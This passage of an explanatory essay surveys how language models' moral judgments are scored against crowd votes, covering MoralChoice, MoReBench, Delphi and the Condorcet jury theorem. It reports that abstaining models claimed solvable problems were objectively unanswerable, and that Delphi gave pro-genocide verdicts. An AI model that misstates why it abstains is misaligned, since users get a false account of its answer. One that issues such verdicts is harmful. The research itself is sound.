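Giving the same credit on every item is a problem, but a builder who has kept the votes can instead set the credit to twice the minority's share. "People disagree" then earns 0.8 points after a three-to-two vote, 0.4 after four to one, and nothing after a unanimous vote. With five annotators, it would average 0.62 points on the wedding and 0.10 on the jar. If mismatches carry no penalty, a firm answer averages 0.59 and 1.00, so hedging scores slightly higher on the wedding and much lower on the jar.

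This credit is appropriate only when a model claims that people disagree. It would also reward a model that says "I'm unsure" about the wedding, although the votes contain no information about the model's confidence. If a model can state a percentage, measuring how far it is from the vote shares tests the claim about disagreement more precisely.

### MoralChoice and answer probabilities

Researchers can also ignore the model's wording and measure how often it picks each option. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MoralChoice dataset for this purpose. Each item describes a situation and two possible actions. The dataset has 687 *low-ambiguity* items, such as whether to brake for a pedestrian or hit them, and 680 *high-ambiguity* ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

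GPT-4 generated 1,142 candidates for the low-ambiguity part, and the team kept those where a majority of three annotators judged one action clearly preferable. For the high-ambiguity part, the team wrote 100 dilemmas, used an older OpenAI model to generate about 2,000 more in the same style, and removed duplicates and incoherent ones. Annotators marked which moral rules each action broke, but they didn't vote on which action was better. "High-ambiguity" is therefore the team's own classification, and nearly everyone might agree on some of these items.

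The team gave each item to a model in six forms, using three wordings (choose A or B, repeat the preferred option, or answer yes or no to "Do you prefer this action over that one?") with the actions in both orders. The model answered each form five times for low-ambiguity items and ten times for high-ambiguity ones. A program then matched every reply to an action by looking first for the exact expected words, then for common variants, and finally for words with the same stem.

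The *action likelihood* is the share of valid replies to one form that choose a given action. Averaging it over the six forms gives the *marginal action likelihood*. The entropy of these averaged shares, or *marginal entropy*, measures the model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1.

A high marginal entropy can mean two things, which the team separates with two further measures. One is the average entropy within a single form. The other is consistency, which is 1 minus the average KL divergence between each form's shares and the overall shares. Suppose one model picks at random every time, and another always picks whichever action comes first:

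| | Picks at random | Always picks the first action |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal action likelihood | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Average entropy within a form | 1 | 0 |
| Consistency across forms | 1 | 0 |

Only the model that picks at random behaves as if it were undecided between the actions. The other model would look completely decisive to a researcher who used only one question form and one option order.

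MoralChoice handles refusals less well. Its prompts forbid replies that begin with "I cannot" or "As an AI language model", and it excludes invalid answers when calculating likelihoods. If a model refuses a question form nine times out of ten and chooses an action once, its likelihood for that action is 1, meaning complete certainty. If it refuses all ten times, MoralChoice sets the likelihood to 0.5, meaning complete uncertainty. Refusals were rare in the 2023 survey, so this probably had little effect on the results, but it could matter for a model that refuses often.

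Of the 28 models in that survey, most chose the sensible action on low-ambiguity items and were uncertain on high-ambiguity ones. GPT-4 and a few others had clear preferences even on the high-ambiguity items, choosing one action about 80% of the time. Such preferences have since become normal. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested 22 newer models on 302 of the high-ambiguity dilemmas, and 19 of the models usually favored the action that follows the moral rule. For most companies, newer releases favored it more strongly than older ones. The comparison with the survey is inexact because the 302 dilemmas include only those in which exactly one action breaks the rule, and these may be easier to decide.

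### Models that rarely choose indecision

Forbidding models to answer "I cannot" forces them to be decisive. Dickerson and colleagues tested whether models would express indecision if given the option, using the kidney choices that McElfresh and colleagues had given to people. When models had to pick a patient, they chose the one less popular among models 0.2% to 6% of the time, depending on the model. People chose the patient less popular among people 17% of the time. When they could flip a coin instead, people often did, but models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped more than the other models but much less than people.

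The team then replaced the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash were indecisive, but indecision stayed rare throughout. The models were from 2025 or earlier.

Training on human choices made the models indecisive, but often about different choices than the people were. Dickerson and colleagues took 40 choices from each of 132 people, trained four open models on the first 30 and tested them on the last 10. None of these models had been indecisive before training, but afterward they flipped the coin fairly often. Over 60% of their flips were on choices that the person had decided, and they failed to flip on more than 75% of the choices where the person had flipped.

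These figures are poor, but a perfect score was impossible because people differ in how readily they flip a coin, and the prompt described only the two patients, not the person whose choice the model was predicting. If people flip 30% of the time, as they did in McElfresh and colleagues' first experiment, then 70% of a model's random flips will fall on cases where the person chose a patient. The trained models may therefore have been only slightly better than chance at predicting when people would flip. Comparing the model's rate of flipping on each pair with the share of people who flip on that pair would be fairer.

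The best of the four, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 66% of the choices correctly when a coin flip was an option, up from 45% before training. A simple decision tree trained on the same data got 64%. A model can therefore become much more accurate and still be bad at recognizing when people hesitate.

### When "Unknown" doesn't mean unsure

Models can also abstain too much. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The researchers call this *abstention inflation*.

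To find out whether the models had really been unable to answer, the team repeated the problems they had abstained on, this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model that can solve a share k of the problems and guesses on the rest gets k + (1 − k)/2 right, so a score of 66% implies that k is about a third. On this estimate, the models could solve about a third of the problems they had abstained on, and may really have been unable to solve the rest. They scored about 79% on the full set of problems without the option to abstain, so they did tend to abstain on harder ones.

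When the models abstained and were asked whether they had been incapable of answering or the problem was objectively unanswerable, they chose the second explanation 95% to 100% of the time, even though every one of these problems had a definite answer. A model that makes the same mistake about the wedding would tell a user that nobody can say who was right, when it should have said only that it was unsure.

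Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with a random word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often. They conclude that the extra option triggers abstention, whatever its wording. This is weaker evidence of insincerity than the 66%, because a model can reasonably treat a meaningless option as "none of these". One model explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

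It isn't clear how much of this applies to moral questions. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice tests with four options had little effect, and within one family of models, larger models were less prone to abstention inflation. In the kidney experiment, models almost completely ignored a third option. How often a model abstains therefore depends heavily on the task and format, and the rate alone is poor evidence of how uncertain the model is.

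A researcher can run the same check on moral items by removing the "unsure" option and repeating the question in several forms. If a model says it is unsure about the wedding but then answers "wrong" in every form and every run, its first answer didn't reflect wavering between verdicts. It may still have been a fair report that the case is close, since people who see two patients as equal also pick one when they have to.

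### Labels that include a condition

A conditional answer is useful if the fact it depends on changes people's verdicts. Suppose 80% of people would call it wrong to miss the wedding if the narrator already had a good job, but only 30% would if the narrator had been out of work for a year. If the two situations are equally common, the overall share is 55%, so the flat answer "wrong" matches a random person 55% of the time. The answer "wrong if the narrator had a job, otherwise not wrong" matches 75% of the time once the facts are known. If the share were 55% in both situations, the condition would add nothing and might just be a way to avoid answering.

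To score "it depends" answers, builders need labels that record when a verdict holds. May, Flek and Welch (2024) collected such labels in *A Perspectivist Corpus of Numbers in Social Judgements*, using 898 statements from Commonsense Norm Bank that contain a number. They asked annotators for the range of numbers within which each statement's verdict would still be right. For "You shouldn't spend _ dollars on jewelry", one annotator answered 0 to infinity and another 5,000 to infinity. Annotators could also reject the verdict for every number, and did so in 16% of responses. Thirty people took part, and three to six of them annotated each statement.

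Suppose five annotators do this for the statement "It's okay to miss your brother's wedding for a job interview if you have been out of work for _ months." One accepts any number. Three others accept it from 1, 6 and 12 months upward, and the fifth rejects it for every number:

| Months out of work | Annotators who accept missing the wedding |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 5 |
| 1 | 2 of 5 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 |
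| 12 | 4 of 5 |

Three of the five annotators each have a cutoff for the length of unemployment, while one of the others accepts any length and the other accepts none. A model that answers "it depends on how long the narrator had been out of work" is right about most of this panel, and a model that also names six months gives the point where the majority changes.

May and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the count of numbers that two annotators' ranges share by the count of numbers that either range includes. The average was 0.39, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that annotators disagreed on the verdict. One annotator approved of buying alcohol for a brother aged 18 or older, and another for a brother aged 20 or older, so both approved of the original case, in which the brother was 25. The team replaced infinite upper limits with the highest finite number given, so if these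 were the only two responses, the ranges would be 18 to 20 and 20 to 20, and the agreement score would be one third.

The ranges are also ambiguous, which a builder would need to fix. One annotator gave 10 to 250 dollars as an unacceptable amount to spend on pornography, and presumably didn't mean that spending more would be acceptable. The instructions asked for a range in which the verdict holds, but some people may have given typical values instead of limits.

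### Conditions without numbers

Most conditions aren't numbers, and a builder can test these by writing two versions of a story and comparing the votes, as *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* did with 20 dilemmas and 132 people. Each participant saw only one version of a dilemma. The share of people choosing the action that breaks a rule rose by 12.2 percentage points when the person affected was a relative or friend instead of a stranger, by 10.5 points when the story described suffering vividly, and by 8.3 points when it spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule.

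Most of the models, by contrast, responded most strongly to the benefits. A model could agree with people on the original dilemmas and still respond differently to new facts. It could, for example, give the right verdict on the wedding but name the wrong fact as the one the verdict depends on. Twenty dilemmas are too few to rank models on this, but the design is sound because it compares the condition a model names with how people actually voted.

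In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tried to discover the conditions automatically. They wrote 50 variants of each of six acts, such as stealing, euthanasia and killing to protect someone, and 101 participants judged whether to blame the person who acted, support them or stay neutral. Each participant judged about 50 scenarios, so each scenario had about 17 judgments.

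The COMETH system first groups the variants of an act by how the votes divided. It compares each new scenario with the existing groups using KL divergence, adds it to the closest group if the divergence is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new group. It merges groups that become too similar. A language model then identifies features that the scenarios in one group share and those in other groups lack, and the system learns how strongly each feature predicts membership in a group. For euthanasia, the feature "explicit consent only" predicted membership in a group of scenarios that people mostly supported.

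The published example is a farmer who shoots a stranger walking toward his barn at night. About 59% of participants supported him, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. The language model listed "armed attacker" among the features present, although the only weapon the story implies is the farmer's. A condition extracted this way needs a human check before it goes into an answer key.

COMETH matched the most common human judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when the same language models judged the scenarios directly. With three possible answers, random guessing would match about 33% of the time, so the baseline is very weak. The test also misses what makes the method interesting, because it only checks each group's most popular answer against the scenario's most popular answer. Morlat and colleagues concede that uncertainty estimates or an option to abstain would better reflect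 how ambiguous the scenarios are.

### Grading the reasoning by rubric

A researcher who grades the reasons in a reply doesn't need a gold label for the verdict. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy to write grading criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, and the full set has 23,018, with weights from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important). Another expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma. Researchers then use a language model to check whether a reply meets each criterion.

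A short rubric for the wedding might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Considers what the wedding meant to the brother | +3 |
| Asks whether the interview could have been moved | +2 |
| Considers how badly the narrator needed a job | +2 |
| Suggests a way to make amends | +1 |
| Advises lying to the brother about the reason | −3 |

A reply earns a positive criterion's weight by meeting it and a negative criterion's weight by avoiding it. The score is the weight earned divided by the total, here 11. A reply that covers the first three points and doesn't recommend lying gets 10/11, or 91%, whichever verdict it reaches. A refusal, or a reply that says only "people disagree", gets 3/11, or 27%, for not recommending a lie. In the real rubrics, negative criteria carry about 10% of the total weight, so a refusal would get roughly 10%.

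To check that the rubrics don't favor one verdict, the team had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is encouraging, but 30 dilemmas may be too few to reveal a small bias. Both sets scored far below 1 even though experts wrote them. The arguments were about 500 words long, which leaves little room to address 20 or more criteria.

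Graders can use rubrics to distinguish a useful hedge from an empty one. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 32.3% on the criteria for helping with the decision, compared with 67.6% for GPT-5. The researchers found that Claude models often recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. These scores are for the models' reasoning before the final reply, so a user may have received more specific advice.

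The experts' judgments still matter, but they now concern what a good answer should mention. Two experts who checked whether replies met the criteria agreed well but not perfectly (kappa = 0.75). The wording of the criteria matters even more. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that many criteria break the benchmark's own rule that they shouldn't depend on one line of argument. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 44% of the 11,450 public criteria more generally, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

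Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that the original scores underestimated the models. They are probably partly right, since some of the original criteria combined several demands. But the rewritten rubric also separates models less. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either Gemma is nearly as good at moral analysis as Opus, or the general criteria are so easy to meet that they no longer measure the difference.

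Zhu and Lazar also acknowledge that the rubrics don't test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it. A reply could name every relevant point about the wedding and still end with a verdict, or a refusal to give one, that those points don't support.

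## Whether crowd agreement can make a moral label correct

A score against crowd labels measures how well a model judges right and wrong only if the labels are right. Nobody can look up whether a narrator did wrong by missing a wedding, so anyone who treats the crowd's label of "wrong" as the correct answer needs a reason to defer to the crowd. The crowd's verdict could be evidence of a moral fact, a record of what a population believes, the result of a fair vote among the people a decision affects, or a minimum standard that any competent judge should meet.

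### The crowd as evidence of moral truth

The *Condorcet jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, is the classic argument that groups find the truth. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct, and each of n people independently picks the correct one with probability p. If n is odd, the majority is correct with probability

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

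where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2. With five judges who are each right 70% of the time, exactly three are right with probability 0.309, four with 0.360 and all five with 0.168. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time, more often than any of its members. If p is above 0.5, the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below 0.5, it approaches 0.

| Annotators | Each is right 70% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time | Each is right 70% of the time on average, but all share a prejudice |
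|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 80% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% | 80% |

In the last column, the prejudice affects a fifth of the items. Annotators are right only 30% of the time on these items and 80% on the rest. Large panels are almost always wrong on the affected items and almost always right on the others, so adding people can't raise overall accuracy much above 80%. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) give a real example of such a prejudice in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. In some parts of Europe, most people hold discriminatory views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn those views.

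Under the theorem, if everyone were independently right 70% of the time on every item, a large population would split about 70 to 30 on every item. A 55 to 45 split on the wedding therefore means that people are right about it either 55% or 45% of the time, and the votes fit both possibilities equally well. Likewise, people are right about the jar either 95% or 5% of the time. Hardly anyone would take the 5% possibility seriously, because we already trust people's judgment about theft, but that trust doesn't come from the votes.

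Talat and colleagues contrast moral questions with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. They call it a category error to treat the two alike, because the ox has a single weight that somebody can check and morality has no such answer. People who believe in moral facts will reply that moral questions do have correct answers, but they still have no direct way to measure how accurate the annotators are. Without that measurement, Condorcet's jury theorem, which relates a majority's accuracy to that of its individual members, is of little use.

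### The crowd as a record of norms

A builder can avoid this problem by treating the label as purely descriptive. A large enough sample can then show that a certain population holds the judgment, but not that the narrator ought to have gone to the wedding. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief held universally in one age can seem absurd in the next, and they mention the 19th-century justification of slavery. A label recording the belief that slavery was justified could have accurately described the views of the people who held it.

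Once a model starts producing moral verdicts, it is hard to keep claiming only that its labels describe what the crowd believes. The fullest public dispute about this concerns a system called Delphi.

### How the Commonsense Norm Bank merged its sources

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Delphi on a collection of 1.7 million items that they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. They built it from five existing datasets whose workers had answered quite different questions:

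| Source | What workers had recorded | What it became | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | A rule of thumb and a rating of the act | A verdict on the act, or a yes or no to the rule | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | An action that follows a norm and one that breaks it | A good or bad verdict on each action | 144,000 |
| Scruples (pairs of actions) | Which action is less ethical | The same comparison | 28,296 |
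| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Whether an online post is offensive or lewd | A verdict on posting it | 28,242 |
| ETHICS (short everyday scenarios) | Whether the narrator clearly did wrong | A good or bad verdict | 20,948 |

Some ETHICS labels changed meaning in the Norm Bank. ETHICS uses "not wrong" for anything that isn't clearly wrong, but the Norm Bank gives the scenario "I used the food with permission" the answer "It's good".

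The collection also contains far fewer separate judgments than items. About 87% of the items come from Social Chemistry 101, which has 292,000 rules. Jiang and colleagues turned each rule into several items by rephrasing the act as a question and by adding or leaving out the situation. For the yes-or-no items, a program also reversed rules. For example, it changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired the reversed version with the answer "no, it is kind". The training fields they list don't include the worker's estimate of how many people would agree with a rule, so training didn't distinguish rules that divide the public from rules that nearly everyone accepts.

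### What Delphi answered

Delphi could often adjust its verdict when a detail changed. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 new situations of varying complexity, and 88.7% of Delphi's answers were correct by their annotators' standard.

The team's best-known figure is 92.8%, which the later journal article describes as how often Delphi's predictions matched crowdworkers' labels. It seems to be the average of two results in the preprint, where three workers judged whether Delphi's written answers were plausible. A majority accepted 91.2% of its free-form answers and 94.3% of its yes-or-no answers. Giving a plausible answer is easier than matching a label, and workers might well accept either verdict on an item like the wedding. When Delphi had to classify acts as positive, negative or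 a matter of personal discretion, it matched the stored label 80.4% of the time.

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi on a public website in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors could easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it. In a milder example it gives, Delphi's verdicts were that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was acceptable but spending $15 billion was wasteful. Within days the site had a disclaimer, and soon afterward visitors had to tick three boxes before asking a question.

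Jiang and colleagues published some of Delphi's failures themselves. Delphi labeled practicing drums okay at 12:15 p.m. and rude at 12:30. It labeled torturing a cat in secret cruel, but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" okay. It also labeled genocide okay "if it creates jobs". Most people disagree with the two "okay" labels for torture and genocide, so these are failures even for a system that only predicts opinion.

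### Description presented as prescription

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021, revised 2022), Talat and colleagues object that many of the labels aren't moral. Delphi, for example, answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is a health problem, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee if you're Mormon, which reflects a religious rule.

Talat and colleagues mainly object to the claim that Delphi is a model of descriptive ethics. They argue that a moral judgment states how things ought to be, so a system that produces moral judgments is normative whatever its builders intend. Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, called the Norm Bank a "moral textbook" for machines. Talat and colleagues reply that a descriptive model doesn't need a textbook, because it doesn't make decisions.

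Jiang and colleagues present the diversity of their annotators' judgments as a strength. Conflicting judgments are expected in a description of a society, but in a single moral guide they are contradictions. Talat and colleagues argue that praising them amounts to wanting a guide that contradicts itself. They also worry that nobody is clearly accountable for Delphi's verdicts, since the workers never saw the new cases it judges and Delphi can't answer for the verdicts itself.

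The argument that any system producing verdicts must be normative seems too strong. Readers of a travel guidebook understand from context that "it is rude to eat with your left hand" describes local manners. But Delphi's context suggested that its verdicts were normative, since its builders named it after an oracle and it answered questions such as "Can I...?" with a bare verdict.

### The reply, from 2022 to 2025

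In a 2022 revision of their preprint, Jiang and colleagues answered that people can report moral opinions without endorsing them. Their example is the World Values Survey, which has collected moral views in many countries since 1981. The social scientists who run it don't aim to promote the views they report.

A survey reports what percentage of people in a particular country hold a view. A survey about the wedding would show that 55% condemn the narrator and 45% don't. Delphi's format allows only an answer such as "it's wrong", without a population or percentage. The defense would be much stronger if Delphi had answered "most American crowdworkers would call this wrong".

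The team also conceded that their evaluation was partly prescriptive. They tested whether Delphi agreed that 213 groups of people have 38 rights taken from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi failed in 1.3% of cases, and in 6.1% of those about groups such as poor, homeless or rich people. When the team asked whether people *should* have each right, failures fell to 0.2%. If most annotators had denied some group a right, a model that predicted their opinions perfectly would have failed this test, so the test makes sense only if human rights take precedence over the crowd's opinion.

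Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) make more careful claims in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They say Delphi was trained to predict the judgments of US participants, and they release the Norm Bank "without necessarily endorsing the correctness or appropriateness of those judgements". They write that Delphi isn't ready to be an authority on everyday decisions, and they leave open whether a successor should ever give moral advice.

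They also defend the approach by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in people's judgments of many cases. Rawls later argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", so that principles of justice can correct common judgments as well as be corrected by them. This supports collecting judgments as a starting point, but not treating the crowd's judgments as final. Rawls also wanted judgments from competent people who had considered a case carefully, which a crowdworking site can't guarantee.

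The article describes two attempts to improve on Delphi. For Delphi+, the team collected new crowd judgments on 78,131 questions from the website, many about race, gender and other identities, and failures on the human-rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Delphi-Hybrid combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and selects the verdict that creates the fewest contradictions. It did 3.7% better than Delphi on morally extreme questions from the website and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. The team considers Delphi-Hybrid an improvement despite its lower Norm Bank score, so they no longer treat a closer match with the crowd as always better.

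The 2025 article doesn't always distinguish predicting the crowd's judgments from being right about morality. It reports that GPT-4 matched 79.5% of those judgments, and presents the lower scores of general language models as evidence of their limited "moral sense". If the labels only describe what some American workers think, a lower score shows that GPT-4 is worse at predicting their judgments. The article doesn't give the further argument needed to show that GPT-4 is worse at morality.

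### The crowd as voters

When people disagree about a decision that has to bind everyone, a vote is a common way to make it fairly. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to machines, using choices that 1.3 million people made on the Moral Machine website. The system learns a model of each voter's preferences from their choices, averages these models into one model of society's preferences, and uses a voting rule to choose an outcome in a new dilemma.

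A fair vote makes a decision legitimate even if there is no moral truth or the crowd is incompetent. For example, the losers of a fair election may have reason to accept the result even if it produces a bad policy. But fairness doesn't make the decision correct. A builder who relies on this argument should therefore call the label "the option we adopted", which doesn't suit a test question because its answer is supposed to be correct.

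Minorities can also object that majority labels may overrule the same people every time and give them no recourse. Suppose a community votes on 40 questions and divides 55 to 45 on each. If people's views on the different questions are unrelated, nearly everyone wins some votes and loses others, and the average person wins 22. If the same 45% lose every time, they win none, while everyone else wins all 40. The vote counts are identical in both cases, so they don't show whether the same people always lose. Democracies try to protect permanent minorities with rights, courts and the chance to persuade others before the next vote. A file of gold labels has none of these. Talat and colleagues call deriving a moral guide from stored judgments "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to take part or argue back.

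The system that Noothigattu and colleagues propose partly addresses this, since it can learn from everyone who takes part. But people who visit a website about car accidents aren't the same group as people who cross roads, and voters never see the dilemmas that the system decides on their behalf. The annotators of most moral datasets have an even weaker claim to represent anyone, because dataset builders recruited them to label text. It is also hard to see why the wedding needs a vote. A self-driving car has to do something, and society may want one rule for all cars, but the two brothers can disagree about the wedding without anyone settling it for them.

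### The crowd as a minimum standard

A builder can also argue that it doesn't matter why people agree about the charity jar. People condemn the theft whether they care most about honesty, property, charity or the law, so the label "wrong" holds under almost any moral outlook. This is the most modest defense of crowd labels and probably the strongest. It doesn't support any label for the wedding, because a large minority rejects whichever answer is chosen.

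If passing a minimum standard means never failing badly, though, researchers should report the worst failures along with the average. Crowd workers accepted 92.8% of Delphi's answers, but Delphi still rated genocide as acceptable under one description. Near-universal agreement can also be wrong, as the history of slavery shows, so the standard can share the moral errors of the society that sets it.

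Even a perfect score wouldn't fully establish moral competence. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. A model that condemned the theft only because the words "took" and "charity" often appear in stories about wrongdoing would perform well on the jar case without being competent.

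The distinction matters most in cases that the test didn't cover. According to UAB, the university of one of the paper's authors, the paper argues that proof of competence is likely to be the best evidence of "reliable moral performance at scale". UAB's report gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision where people would want such proof.

Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. With the jar, a researcher might first change details that shouldn't matter, such as the jar's color, and then ones that should, such as whether the cashier had told the narrator to take the money. A competent model would change its verdict only in the second case. Crowd votes can still help by showing which changes people consider relevant. But one country's crowd can't by itself supply a standard for AI that people use all over the world. Haas and colleagues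 list moral pluralism as a challenge and argue that it demands a new standard for such AI.

### "Agreement" instead of "accuracy"

LaCroix and Luccioni observe that researchers have no generally accepted standard for measuring how ethical an AI system is. Clausen and colleagues propose changing the vocabulary as a modest first step. If the labels come from a crowd, researchers should report a model's "agreement" with people instead of its "accuracy", and call an unpopular verdict "unexpected" instead of "morally wrong". RoBERTa-large's 90.4% on ETHICS would then be described as its agreement with a group of English-speaking crowdworkers, which the votes can support.

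Clausen and colleagues also ask for representative samples, but they stress that even perfect representation wouldn't produce correct moral answers. They would therefore like to see more measures that depend less on human verdicts, or don't need them at all:

| Measure | What the researcher checks | Wedding example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | Whether the verdict stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | "I missed my brother's wedding" and "I wasn't at my brother's wedding" get the same verdict |
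| Logical consistency | Whether the model follows a moral rule in the prompt | Given the rule that family comes before work, the model condemns the narrator |
| Theoretical certainty | Whether the model is less certain where moral theories conflict | The model is less sure if duty and overall happiness favor different choices |
| Empirical certainty | Whether the model is less certain where people disagree | The model is less sure about the wedding than about the jar |

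Only the last one needs votes, and it uses them to measure disagreement, not to decide which answers are correct. The consistency tests can also reveal problems that a comparison with human labels misses. Clausen and colleagues cite Bonagiri and colleagues (2024), whose results suggest that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its consistency across paraphrases. They also cite Rao and colleagues (2023), who found that models followed the rules in their prompts less reliably when those rules conflicted with Western values.

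A model can be consistently wrong. A model that labels every theft acceptable, however the story is worded, has perfect semantic consistency. If a prompt contains a cruel rule, the most logically consistent model is the one that applies it most reliably. Certainty has a similar weakness, because a model can be uncertain about exactly the items it should be uncertain about and still judge all the others wrongly.

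Consistency is still useful for finding errors. If two descriptions mean the same thing and get opposite verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong, assuming the question has a right answer. Suppose a model judges 100 scenarios in two wordings each and gives opposite verdicts on 10 of them. At least 10 of its 200 verdicts, or 5%, must then be wrong, and the researcher can know this without collecting any human votes. Such a test would have caught Delphi's verdicts about torturing a cat unseen. It gives only a minimum, since the 180 verdicts on the other 90 scenarios could all be wrong too. A sensible test would therefore also check agreement on clear cases, which would catch a model that consistently excuses theft.

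### How realists, relativists and pluralists read the 55%

Whether the wedding case has a right answer is a question for *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true. Three common positions in metaethics lead to different interpretations of the same votes.

*Moral realists* believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, one side is probably mistaken about the wedding, and it could be the 55%. The split is evidence only insofar as people tend to be right about such questions. A realist who thinks that majorities get 60% of close family questions right should put the probability that the narrator did wrong at 60%, and polling another million people wouldn't raise it. A realist could also decide that the story has no answer as told, because the verdict depends on details it leaves out, such as whether the brother minded or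 how badly the narrator needed the job.

*Moral relativists* hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to some standard, usually that of a culture or a person. Relativism seems to give crowds the most authority, because a community's judgments help determine what is right for that community. It works well for the nursing-home item, which 90% of northerners and 20% of southerners condemn. A relativist can accept "wrong" as the correct label in the north and "not wrong" in the south. But the wedding divides both communities 55 to 45, so neither has a clear standard on which to base a label. If the standard belongs to each person instead, "wrong" is correct for 55% of people and incorrect for the rest. A well-known objection to relativism about communities is that a reformer who opposes a prejudice that nearly everyone shares would be mistaken by definition, at least until enough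 people changed their minds.

*Moral pluralists* believe there are several basic values, such as loyalty to family and the need to support oneself, and that no single scale ranks them in every conflict. A pluralist can accept that the narrator had a real duty to the brother and a real reason to go to the interview, and that reasonable people may weigh these differently. The 55% and the 45% may then both have defensible answers, in which case a gold label that marks either as an error is mistaken. Some answers are still unacceptable. Someone who excuses the narrator because they think brothers don't matter has ignored one of the values instead of weighing it.

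A pluralist's answer key would list the acceptable verdicts along with the reasons that make them acceptable. Votes can be used to find candidates for that list but not to determine which ones belong on it, because 45% of people may hold a view out of prejudice while 5% hold another for a good reason that the others overlooked.
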